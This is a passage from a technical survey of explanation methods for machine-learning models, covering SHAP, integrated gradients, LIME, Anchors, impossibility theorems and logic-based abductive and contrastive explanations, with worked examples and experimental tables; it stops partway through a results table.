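These methods thus conflict partly because they use different neighborhoods. Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be best everywhere. Let d(f,G) be the smallest worst-case loss over the whole input space that any surrogate in the class G can achieve. If a surrogate in G has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighborhood of the instance, then however small ε is, its loss reaches at least d(f,G) in some other neighborhood.

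The surrogate belongs to G, so its worst loss over the whole input space is at least d(f,G). To complete the proof, one only has to find an input where the loss is that large and construct a neighborhood that includes it. In the two-feature model, every linear formula is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four inputs. The narrow fit, 1.5 − 0.5·x₁, is exact for three inputs, but it gives 1.5 for (0,0), where the model's output is −0.5.

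The bad neighborhood in the theorem may contain no input a user cares about. But the theorem does imply that an explanation can be best only for a specified neighborhood. Given a neighborhood, a loss and a class of surrogates, the best surrogate is the one that minimizes the average loss over that neighborhood.

To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose a test called *model recovery*, which requires a method to return the model when that model is linear. For continuous features, methods that add noise pass, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. The test is a reasonable minimum requirement, but passing it shows little about how a method behaves on a strongly nonlinear model, which is where people need explanations.

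An experiment on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. The methods that switch features off did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when it added noise. A fidelity test can therefore favor a method merely because the test and the method use the same kind of neighborhood.

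### What a local explanation can reveal

Even a surrogate that fits its neighborhood perfectly may leave its recipient knowing little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* provides a criterion for whether an explanation is informative. Let F_predict be the set of models that the recipient considers possible after seeing the output for the instance, and let F_explain be the subset for which the explanation is also valid. The explanation is informative if, on a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those in F_predict. The main theorems assume continuous features and a data distribution with positive density.

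| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, even with a limit on the size of the gradient | Also limited in how fast its gradient can change |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of at most a known depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of at most a known depth |
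| Anchor with precision exactly 1 | – | A decision tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or a continuous function | A tree of at most a known depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or a continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results all construct a model that behaves arbitrarily on the sample but still has the given explanation. For gradients, the proof changes the function in a region around the instance that is too small to contain any sample point. For an anchor with a precision of 0.95, a deep tree can put each sample point in its own tiny leaf, with any label, and adjust the rest of the rule's region to keep the precision at exactly 0.95. SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and its output on inputs that share an exact feature value with the instance. A random sample of continuous data almost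 never contains such an input, so a deep tree can fit the sample without changing the scores.

These constructions fail if the model can't change quickly, if it can't add more leaves, or if the explanation determines the output throughout a region. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and the nearest counterfactual both determine the output in this way. For the counterfactual, every input closer to the instance must have the original label. But Anchors can't establish by sampling that an anchor's precision is exactly 1, and ordinary counterfactual software doesn't prove that it has found the nearest change.

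Collecting more explanations doesn't help. The negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that the anchors don't overlap.

Suppose instead that there are only four possible inputs, and that the recipient knows that f(1,1) = 1 and that LIME, weighting all inputs equally, returned 0.5·x₁ + 1·x₂ with no constant term. The fit is 0.5 too high at (1,1). An equally weighted least-squares fit to these four inputs has errors of equal size, with one sign at (1,1) and (0,0) and the opposite sign at the other two, so the recipient can work out f at every input. An explanation can therefore rank the wrong feature first for this instance and still be fully informative to someone who knows how LIME computed it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* accordingly treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

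The negative results are also about what can be concluded with certainty, so an engineer who has good reason to think that a model is fairly smooth can still learn something from a gradient, even if a wildly irregular model would have the same one. According to the paper, local explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data, but the problem lies in high-stakes uses, where people draw conclusions about other inputs and expect them to hold. The theorems apply even when the provider is honest, and other research has shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate local explanations.

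As a remedy, the paper suggests supplying a fact about the model's complexity, such as a tree's depth, along with the explanation. This may help very little in practice, because the proof for trees of limited depth uses a sample large enough to cover every leaf, which for a depth of 20 means about a million inputs.

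## Feature scores derived from axioms

LIME's scores depend on a neighborhood that somebody has to choose, usually without a compelling reason to prefer one. Researchers who derive a method from axioms try to avoid such choices. They list properties that any reasonable set of scores should have, then look for a formula whose scores have all of them. If they can prove that only one formula qualifies, anyone who accepts the properties must accept its scores. The best-known examples are SHAP and integrated gradients.

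### Shapley's axioms

The formula behind SHAP comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 studied how to divide the proceeds of cooperation. A *game* in this sense has n players and a worth v(S) for every set S of players, such as the profit those players could make without the others. Shapley looked for a rule that gives each player i a score φᵢ. In their usual modern form, the axioms are these:

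- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the worth of all the players together, minus the worth of the empty set.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the worths in one game are the sums of the worths in two others, so are the scores.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four:

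φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't include i. To see what this means, suppose that the players join one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in worth when they join. Then φᵢ is player i's average credit over all n! orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

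A short proof shows that no other rule satisfies the axioms. It starts with a game in which a set of players is worth some number c if it contains every member of a team T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency makes each score c/|T|. Any game whose empty set is worth nothing is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines all the scores. If the empty set has some other worth, one can first subtract that amount from every set's worth.

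### Choosing the worth of a feature set

The proof assumes that the worth of every set of players is given. A company may know what profit two of its divisions would make without the others, but a model has no output for just an applicant's income and age. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on using Shapley values to explain the answers to database queries, points out that a classifier needs a value for every feature. Anyone applying Shapley's formula to a model must therefore first decide what a set of features is worth.

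SHAP uses the expected output given the known features. This expectation depends on assumptions about the other features, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The *observational* version averages over inputs that share the known values, so it takes correlations into account. The *interventional* version draws the other features from their own distribution, regardless of the known values.

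Suppose a model returns the value of feature 1 and does not use feature 2, and the data contain only the inputs (1,1) and (0,0), equally often. For the instance (1,1), the observational scores are 0.25 for each feature, because anyone who knows feature 2 can infer feature 1. The interventional scores are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Both pairs satisfy Shapley's axioms. The null player axiom applies to the game, and feature 2 is not a null player in the observational game, even though the model's output does not depend on it.

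A feature's score also depends on the range of the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose features are 16 and 4. Feature 2 gets a score of −3 if it is uniformly distributed between 2 and 5, but +12 if it is uniformly distributed between 2 and 8, even though raising it would lower the person's output in both cases. The sign changes because 4² = 16 is above the average square in the first population (13) and below it in the second (28).

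### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients applies the same approach to neural networks and other models with gradients. With a straight path from the reference input, or *baseline*, b to the instance x, the formula is:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called *completeness* that corresponds to Shapley's efficiency. They are also additive, give zero to any feature the model never uses, and are identical for two networks that compute the same function.

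For f = x₁·x₂, with the instance (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), the gradient with respect to feature 1 is x₂, which equals t at each point (t,t) on the line from the baseline to the instance. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so feature 1 gets a score of 0.5, and feature 2 gets the same score by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between f(1,1) and f(0,0).

The baseline and the path are choices, as the worths are in Shapley's case. Raising feature 1 first and then feature 2 would give feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1, and these scores also add up correctly. The straight line treats the two features alike, but with (1,0) as the baseline, it gives all the credit to feature 2 because feature 1 never changes.

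### SHAP scores of the two-feature model

The two-feature model has no gradients, but its SHAP scores of 0 and 0.25 take only a few lines to work out. Suppose that all four inputs are equally likely. The expected output is 3/4 if neither feature is known, 1 if only feature 1 is known to be 1, 5/4 if only feature 2 is known to be 1, and 1 if both are known. There are two orders in which someone could learn the features:

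| Order | Credit for feature 1 | Credit for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | 1/4 |

Feature 1, which guarantees the output by itself, gets a score of zero because its two credits cancel. The null player axiom allows this because it requires a zero score for null players but doesn't rule one out for other features. Feature 2 gets a positive score because it raises the expected output by 1/2 when it comes first.

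The model 0.5 + 0.5·x₂ ignores feature 1 entirely, but it also outputs 1 for (1,1), with the same average output of 3/4 and the same SHAP scores of 0 and 1/4. Someone who sees only these numbers can't tell whether feature 1 determines the output or has no effect on it.

### The charge that SHAP scores mislead

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have argued in a series of papers that such cases discredit the theory behind SHAP. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, a minimal set of features that guarantees the output, and *irrelevant* otherwise. In their view, a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with arbitrarily many yes-or-no features.

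To show that the problem isn't limited to invented models, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) computes exact scores for every possible input to two published decision trees. At least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs to a medical tree and 82 of 486 inputs to the other. For models built from five public datasets, the share of tested instances where this happened ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

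One input to the medical tree describes a patient over five years old without petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and place of residence together guarantee the output, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are in neither explanation, yet their score is −0.143, about three times as large in magnitude as the scores for residence and vomiting (0.045 each). These calculations treat every combination of features as equally likely, so scores based on real patients would differ, and the number of reversals might too.

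Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, extended this criticism to models with numerical outputs. They replaced the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 in the two-feature model with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α can be any number except zero and α = 1/4 gives the original model. The SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and α for feature 2, so feature 2 can have an arbitrarily large score even though it is irrelevant.

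They also constructed a continuous model of two features, each between 0 and 2, with the same expected outputs and therefore the same scores. This model is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means there is a limit on how fast its output can change. They argue that smoothing the model until it can be differentiated any number of times would not remove the problem.

The continuous example is less convincing than the original. Feature 1 guarantees the output only when its value is exactly 1. With α = 1/4 and feature 1 at 0.9, the output is 0.9 if feature 2 is 1, but 0.2 if feature 2 is 2. Feature 2 therefore matters a great deal for inputs very close to the instance, so a score that gives it some weight is harder to object to.

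### Which question the scores answer

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores correctly measure something different. By the efficiency axiom, they divide up the difference between the actual output and the expected one. For the two-feature model, they measure how much learning each feature contributes to moving the expected output from 3/4 to 1, averaged over the orders in which one could learn the features. Learning feature 1 raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, while learning feature 2 raises it on average. The petechiae score makes sense in the same way, because learning that the patient has none moves the expected output away from the actual one, even though age and residence are enough to determine the output.

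In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score can differ greatly from its importance in the everyday sense. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives the score of feature i as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it.

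Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this defence among other objections. They reply that they would be mystified if anyone could find a meaning for the scores that did not mislead decision-makers. They add that the smallest sets of changes that alter an output never include irrelevant features. But those sets determine which features are relevant just as the abductive explanations do, so this second argument gives no further reason to accept that notion of relevance as the standard for SHAP.

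Huang and Marques-Silva's stronger argument is against a claim made by SHAP's supporters. They quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced this use of Shapley values for individual predictions and wrote that, thanks to the axioms, the scores will show "any effect the features might have on the classifiers output". The two-feature model is a counterexample, because changing feature 1 changes the output, yet its score is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva add that no sound theory can survive a single counterexample. That is a fair objection to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim, but Shapley's theorem is not about which features guarantee an output.

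Another defense of SHAP is that it has proved useful in practice. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent doctoral thesis that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but defends its use by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity can't establish rigor, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their objection is serious when a score was the only evidence of what a model relied on. Reassessment is less urgent when the score merely suggested a hypothesis that a later experiment confirmed, because the discovery then doesn't depend on the score.

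### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics don't reject Shapley's formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues trace the trouble entirely to the expected output as the measure of worth. They propose another:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature model, the sets {1} and {1,2} are worth 1, while {2} and the empty set are worth 0. Feature 1 adds 1 in either order and feature 2 adds nothing, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on the size of the other outputs, so replacing −0.5 and 1.5 with any numbers except 1 leaves the scores unchanged. They work equally well for categories with no numerical value.

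The same paper describes a milder correction, sSHAP. It replaces the model with a function that returns 1 if the model's output matches its output for the instance being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs ordinary SHAP on that function. On six small decision trees, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, while sSHAP never did. But sSHAP isn't guaranteed to avoid this error, because SHAP scores can also produce it when a model's only outputs are 0 and 1.

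The next table applies Shapley's formula to the instance (1,1) with different definitions of worth.

| Worth of a feature set | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output (SHAP) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Output with the other features set to 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with the other features taken from (0,1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Probability that the output is still 1 (sSHAP) | 0.5 | 0 |
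| 1 if the output is guaranteed, otherwise 0 (corrected) | 1 | 0 |

The scores in each row satisfy all four axioms, and no other scores for that row do. The second and third rows use a single baseline input, an alternative that Huang and Marques-Silva found even more problematic in preliminary experiments. If each of the four inputs serves as the baseline in turn, feature 1 gets 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, and feature 2 gets 1, 0, 0 and 0. The averages, 0 and 0.25, are the SHAP scores in the first row.

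Corrected scores lose some information as well. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They also give no weight to a set of features that preserves the output for 99.9% of inputs. And they can fail to distinguish sufficient features from necessary ones. Suppose one bank approves applicants with high income or high savings, and another requires both. For an applicant who has both, each feature gets a corrected score of 1/2 at either bank, although each is sufficient at the first bank and necessary at the second.

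Such ties follow from a theorem in the same paper. Létoffé and colleagues also assign a worth of 1 to sets of features that can change the output when the other features stay fixed, and prove that this second definition produces the same scores. They see this as a useful connection between two kinds of explanation, but it also means that readers can't tell from a corrected score which definition it comes from.

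Corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For some restricted types of logical circuit, algorithms can compute ordinary SHAP scores efficiently, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

A tool called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features and, in each order, fixes the features one at a time at the instance's values. A feature's score is the share of orders in which fixing it first makes the set of fixed features sufficient for the output. In the experiments, the developers drew enough orders to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the exact score with a probability of 98.5%.

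To save time, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its estimates may be wrong for the model itself.

*The Explanation Game* compared SHAP and nuSHAP in 2025, and Létoffé and colleagues reported the same results in their 2026 overview. The comparison used five kinds of model on eleven datasets, with 50 instances from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. nuSHAP used the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. The tools' five top-ranked features were compared by *rank-biased overlap*, which is 0 if two lists have nothing in common and gives more weight to agreement near the top. The table shows the results when SHAP's features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

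| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbors | 42 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbors | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
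| spectf | Nearest neighbors | 44 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Both papers' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools is reasonable for MNIST and coil2000, but not for iris or mux6. The overlap could not have reached 1 with the settings used, although *The Explanation Game* describes it as surprising that it never did. The weights for the first five ranks add up to only 0.97, and for iris, which has four features, to 0.94. The highest overlaps were 0.97 on corral and mux6 and 0.94 on iris, so the tools seem to have agreed completely on some instances.

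nuSHAP was slower on five of the eleven datasets but much faster on most of the larger ones. It may have saved some work by reusing SHAP's samples.

A low overlap also doesn't show which tool is wrong. *The Explanation Game* counts SHAP's rankings as misleading in almost all of the tests, but the critics define "misleading" as disagreement with their own notion of relevance, which is what nuSHAP estimates. The comparison does show that the two kinds of score often differ on ordinary datasets, which matters to anyone who assumed that SHAP finds the features that guarantee an output. nuSHAP's own ranking may also be wrong on the larger datasets. The MNIST samples averaged about 2,930 images of 784 pixels each, so a set of pixels could count as sufficient just because no sampled image contradicted it.

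### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study what a user can infer from feature scores about how a model behaves near an instance, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the output. Their theorems, which do not rely on abductive explanations, cover every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

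Suppose that a user follows some rule for deciding from the scores whether a claim about the model's nearby behavior is true. Let the rule's sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models for which the claim is true, that the rule accepts it. Let its specificity be the lowest probability, over all models for which the claim is false, that the rule rejects it. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

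In the worst case, the scores are no better than guessing, because a user who ignored them and flipped a coin would also reach 1, with 0.5 for each.

The result requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's behavior near the instance does not determine its behavior elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also give some weight to inputs outside the instance's neighborhood. Completeness then makes the scores depend on outputs far from the instance, so adjusting those outputs can give the same scores to two models that behave differently near it. For example, the two-feature model and 0.5 + 0.5·x₂ both have scores of 0 and 1/4 at (1,1), but changing feature 2 leaves the first model's output at 1 and lowers the second model's to 0.5.

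The theorems do not rule out every use of the scores. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores can reveal its coefficients. A gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. Scores may also still be informative about the networks people actually train, because the bound concerns the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question first. Running the model repeatedly can then work better than a complicated attribution method. For example, a user of the two-feature model needs only one more query, f(1,0), to find out whether feature 2 matters for the instance (1,1).

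*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the impossibility results of Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions with many linear pieces. It proves that scores for single features can also fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

When features are collinear, meaning that they carry largely the same information, retraining a model with a different random seed may produce an equally good model that relies on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked formalization, that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. "Complete" seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features, since the paper's proposed alternative averages over many models and leaves features in the same group tied.

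Shapley's theorem still guarantees a consistent division of whatever worth the user has chosen. But the axioms can't settle the dispute between SHAP and its critics, because both sides' scores satisfy them. The choice between the scores depends on what the recipient wants to know. A bank's analyst who wonders why an applicant scored above the average can use SHAP's expected outputs. An applicant who wants to know which facts were enough for a refusal needs a guarantee that they were enough, and may find the set of features more useful than any division of credit among them.

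## Explanations with logical guarantees

When an application is refused, an abductive explanation is a set of features that were enough for the refusal, and a contrastive explanation is a set of features that would have to change for a different outcome. Both terms have exact definitions, so a program can prove that a set of features meets one of them or find an input showing that it doesn't.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

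Write f for the model and v for the instance. A set of features S is *sufficient* if every input that agrees with v on S gets the same output, and an abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A set Y *can change the output* if

for some input x: x agrees with v on every feature outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set that can change the output and contains no smaller set that can.

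For the instance (1,1) of the two-feature model, {1} is the only AXp and also the only CXp, because changing feature 1 alone changes the output and changing feature 2 alone doesn't.

Requiring numerical outputs to be exactly equal is strict, so *Logic-Based Explainability* lets the user choose a tolerance δ and treats two outputs as the same if they differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.5, the outputs 1 and 1.5 are the same, so fixing feature 2 at 1 is also enough. The instance then has two AXps, {1} and {2}, and one CXp, {1,2}, since only the input (0,0) changes the output by more than 0.5. At this tolerance, feature 2 is relevant by the definition that SHAP's critics use, so they can object only to feature 1's score of zero.

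The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every AXp is a *minimal hitting set* of the CXps, meaning it shares at least one feature with each CXp and no proper subset of it does. Likewise, every CXp is a minimal hitting set of the AXps. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trace this duality to work Reiter published in 1987.

A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every CXp. To prove this, first suppose that a sufficient set S shared no feature with some CXp. All the features of that CXp could then vary while S stayed fixed, and some change to them would change the output, so S would not be sufficient. Now suppose that S shares a feature with every CXp but isn't sufficient. Some input then agrees with v on S but gets a different output. The features on which this input differs from v must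 include a CXp, and S contains none of them, which contradicts the assumption that S shares a feature with every CXp.

The animal classifier in Ignatiev and colleagues' pit viper example is small enough to illustrate the duality. It has one tree per class, each tree tests a single condition, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
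|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, but no feathers, legs, fins or milk. "Reptile" has the highest score, 0.0290. Changing any one of feathers, legs, fins, backbone or milk changes the predicted class, so each is a CXp by itself. Removing only the tail raises "amphibian" to 0.0079, which is still too low to win. Removing only the venom lowers "reptile" to −0.0445, which is still the highest score. Removing both changes the prediction to "amphibian", so the sixth CXp is {tail, venom}.

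There are therefore exactly two AXps, each containing the first five features and either the tail or the venom. Ignatiev and colleagues reported the one with the tail, but the one with the venom is just as correct.

Anchors had explained the same output by the lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins, but no tree in the model tests for hair or teeth. The rule also includes no feature from four of the six CXps, so changing the features in any one of those four can produce a counterexample. The toad, which Ignatiev and colleagues used to refute the rule, corresponds to the last of the four because it has neither tail nor venom.

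### Finding an explanation by deletion

To find an AXp, a program first needs the model in a form that a solver can process. This is simple for trees. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes a constraint, such as "if the animal has a tail, the first tree's score is −0.0547". Further constraints add up the scores for each class, and a final one requires some class other than the actual output to score at least as high. Any feature values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If the solver proves that there are none, the features held fixed are sufficient.

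The *deletion algorithm* begins with every feature fixed at the instance's value. It then frees the features one at a time, querying the solver for a counterexample after each. If none exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. The features still fixed at the end form an AXp.

Ignatiev and colleagues explain why a model classifies a bear as a mammal. If the feathers feature can take any value, the model still predicts mammal, because that class's score of 0.3615 is higher than any other class can reach. If the milk feature can vary too, the solver can construct an animal that has feathers and gives no milk, which the model classifies as a bird, so the explanation must include milk. Every other feature can be dropped, which leaves the explanation that the bear gives milk.

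One pass over the features is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed. If the algorithm cannot free a feature while many others are fixed, it cannot free that feature later, when fewer are fixed.

The order in which the algorithm tries to free features can affect the result. For the pit viper, trying to free the venom before the tail returns the AXp with the tail, and the opposite order returns the AXp with the venom. In the two-feature model, the order makes no difference. Freeing feature 1 allows the output 1.5, while freeing feature 2 allows only the output 1, so the algorithm always returns {1}.

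An AXp can also be needlessly specific about values. The pit viper's explanation includes "no legs", although the model only tests whether an animal has six. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes "inflated" explanations, which replace a single value with the full range of values that preserves the guarantee. Here, "no legs" would become "any number of legs except six", which covers more animals and is closer to what the model does.

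### Short explanations and the shortest one

No feature in an AXp is superfluous, but another AXp may be much shorter. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or passes ten other checks, and an applicant meets both conditions. The deletion algorithm returns the ten checks if it tries to free the guarantor first, but only the guarantor if it tries that last.

Finding the smallest explanation is a harder problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews the known results. For a single decision tree, a program can find some AXp quickly, but finding the smallest is NP-hard. For neural networks, finding the smallest AXp is harder still, in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. The program must search for a small set of features and rule out every counterexample for each candidate, and even checking one candidate can be NP-hard. Smallest CXps are easier to find because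 a single altered input proves that changing a set of features can change the output. A program can find them quickly for decision trees, but not for neural networks.

Finding an explanation close to the smallest size is also hard. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that for neural networks and tree ensembles (models made of many decision trees), no fast algorithm can always find an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest one for a single output, unless P = NP. This holds even if the guarantee only has to cover a fixed dataset.

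These are worst cases, and programs often do better on actual models. On German credit records with 21 features, Ignatiev and colleagues' program took about 8 seconds on average to turn an Anchors rule into an AXp, and these AXps averaged 9.0 features. Finding a smallest AXp took 63 seconds and reduced the average to 6.3 features. On their other four datasets, both tasks took less than two seconds, and the smallest AXps were at most 0.8 features shorter on average.

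### Why tree paths contain redundant conditions

A decision tree uses one arrangement of tests for all inputs, so the path for one instance includes tests needed to classify other instances, whether or not the results matter for this one. *Logic-Based Explainability* states that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large.

Better training can't always remove redundant conditions from a decision tree's paths. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree that computes this rule must check all ten along the path for an applicant with none, since an unchecked sign might be present. Now consider an applicant whose only warning sign is the one checked last on that path. Their own path has ten conditions, nine absent signs and one present, but the present sign alone guarantees the refusal. Reordering the checks only changes which applicant this affects.

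A letter listing all ten conditions would suggest that the absence of nine warning signs contributed to the bank's decision. The tenth sign alone makes up both the AXp and the only CXp, and it is the only thing the applicant needs to change.

For trees, the deletion algorithm doesn't need a solver. After freeing a feature, it checks each leaf with a different output to see whether an input with the remaining fixed values could reach it. The work grows in proportion to the size of the tree, so a bank that uses a readable tree can remove the redundancy from every explanation with very little computation.

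### Testing LIME and Anchors with a solver

A solver can also use a single query to check an explanation produced by another method. In 2019 Ignatiev and colleagues used such checks to assess LIME and Anchors against the whole input space for the first time. They trained boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, with 50 trees per class and at most three questions on any path. They explained the output for every distinct record in five datasets, which covered income, loans, credit and two kinds of repeat offending.

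For each record, the length of LIME's explanation was set to that of an AXp already computed. An explanation was called "optimistic" if it had a counterexample and "pessimistic" if it was sufficient but contained superfluous features.

| Dataset | Anchors: counterexample | LIME: counterexample | LIME: sufficient but redundant | Mean features, Anchors | Mean features, AXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
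| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lending result surprised Ignatiev and colleagues, but the last two columns suggest a reason. One or two features usually determine that model's output, and a search that samples inputs can easily find them. On the German credit data, an AXp needs nine features on average, whereas Anchors stopped at about two, because a rule can be precise enough on its samples with far fewer features than it needs to exclude every exception.

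LIME had fewer counterexamples than Anchors on four of the five datasets, although LIME's developers had designed Anchors as an improvement. The experiment gave LIME an advantage, because a user would not normally know how many features a sufficient explanation needs.

The program could also repair the faulty explanations. It tried to free the features outside the heuristic explanation before those inside it, to keep as much of the original as it could. For the pit viper, it kept "no milk" and "no fins" and replaced the rest.

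### Counterexamples that describe nobody

Some of these counterexamples may be inputs that could never occur. A solver searching for an input that changes the output might combine "husband" with "never married", or a newborn's age with a mortgage. If an explanation fails only on such inputs, the failure doesn't seem to matter. Allowing impossible inputs also affects formal explanations, which may need extra features just to rule them out.

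Yu and colleagues address this by giving the solver background knowledge. They write the knowledge as a condition φ that every realistic input meets, and change the definition of a sufficient set to:

for every input x that satisfies φ: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

They obtain φ from the training data. Their program removes the output column and then treats each value of each feature as a class to predict. It searches for short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married". On average, it found about 2,000 rules per dataset.

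When fewer inputs are possible, AXps can only get shorter or stay the same length. On the income data, the average size of the smallest AXp for a boosted-tree model fell from 5.0 features to 2.8. CXps tend to get longer, because the rules exclude some of the easiest ways to change the output. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". Without background knowledge, changing only his marital status to "married" is a CXp. Under one of the rules, however, every man who is not in a family is separated, so the CXp must also include his relationship.

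Yu and colleagues then checked LIME, SHAP and Anchors on 62 versions of 24 public datasets. The models were decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks, whose weights can take only two values. Each cell gives the percentage of explanations that were sufficient, first without and then with background knowledge.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
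|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
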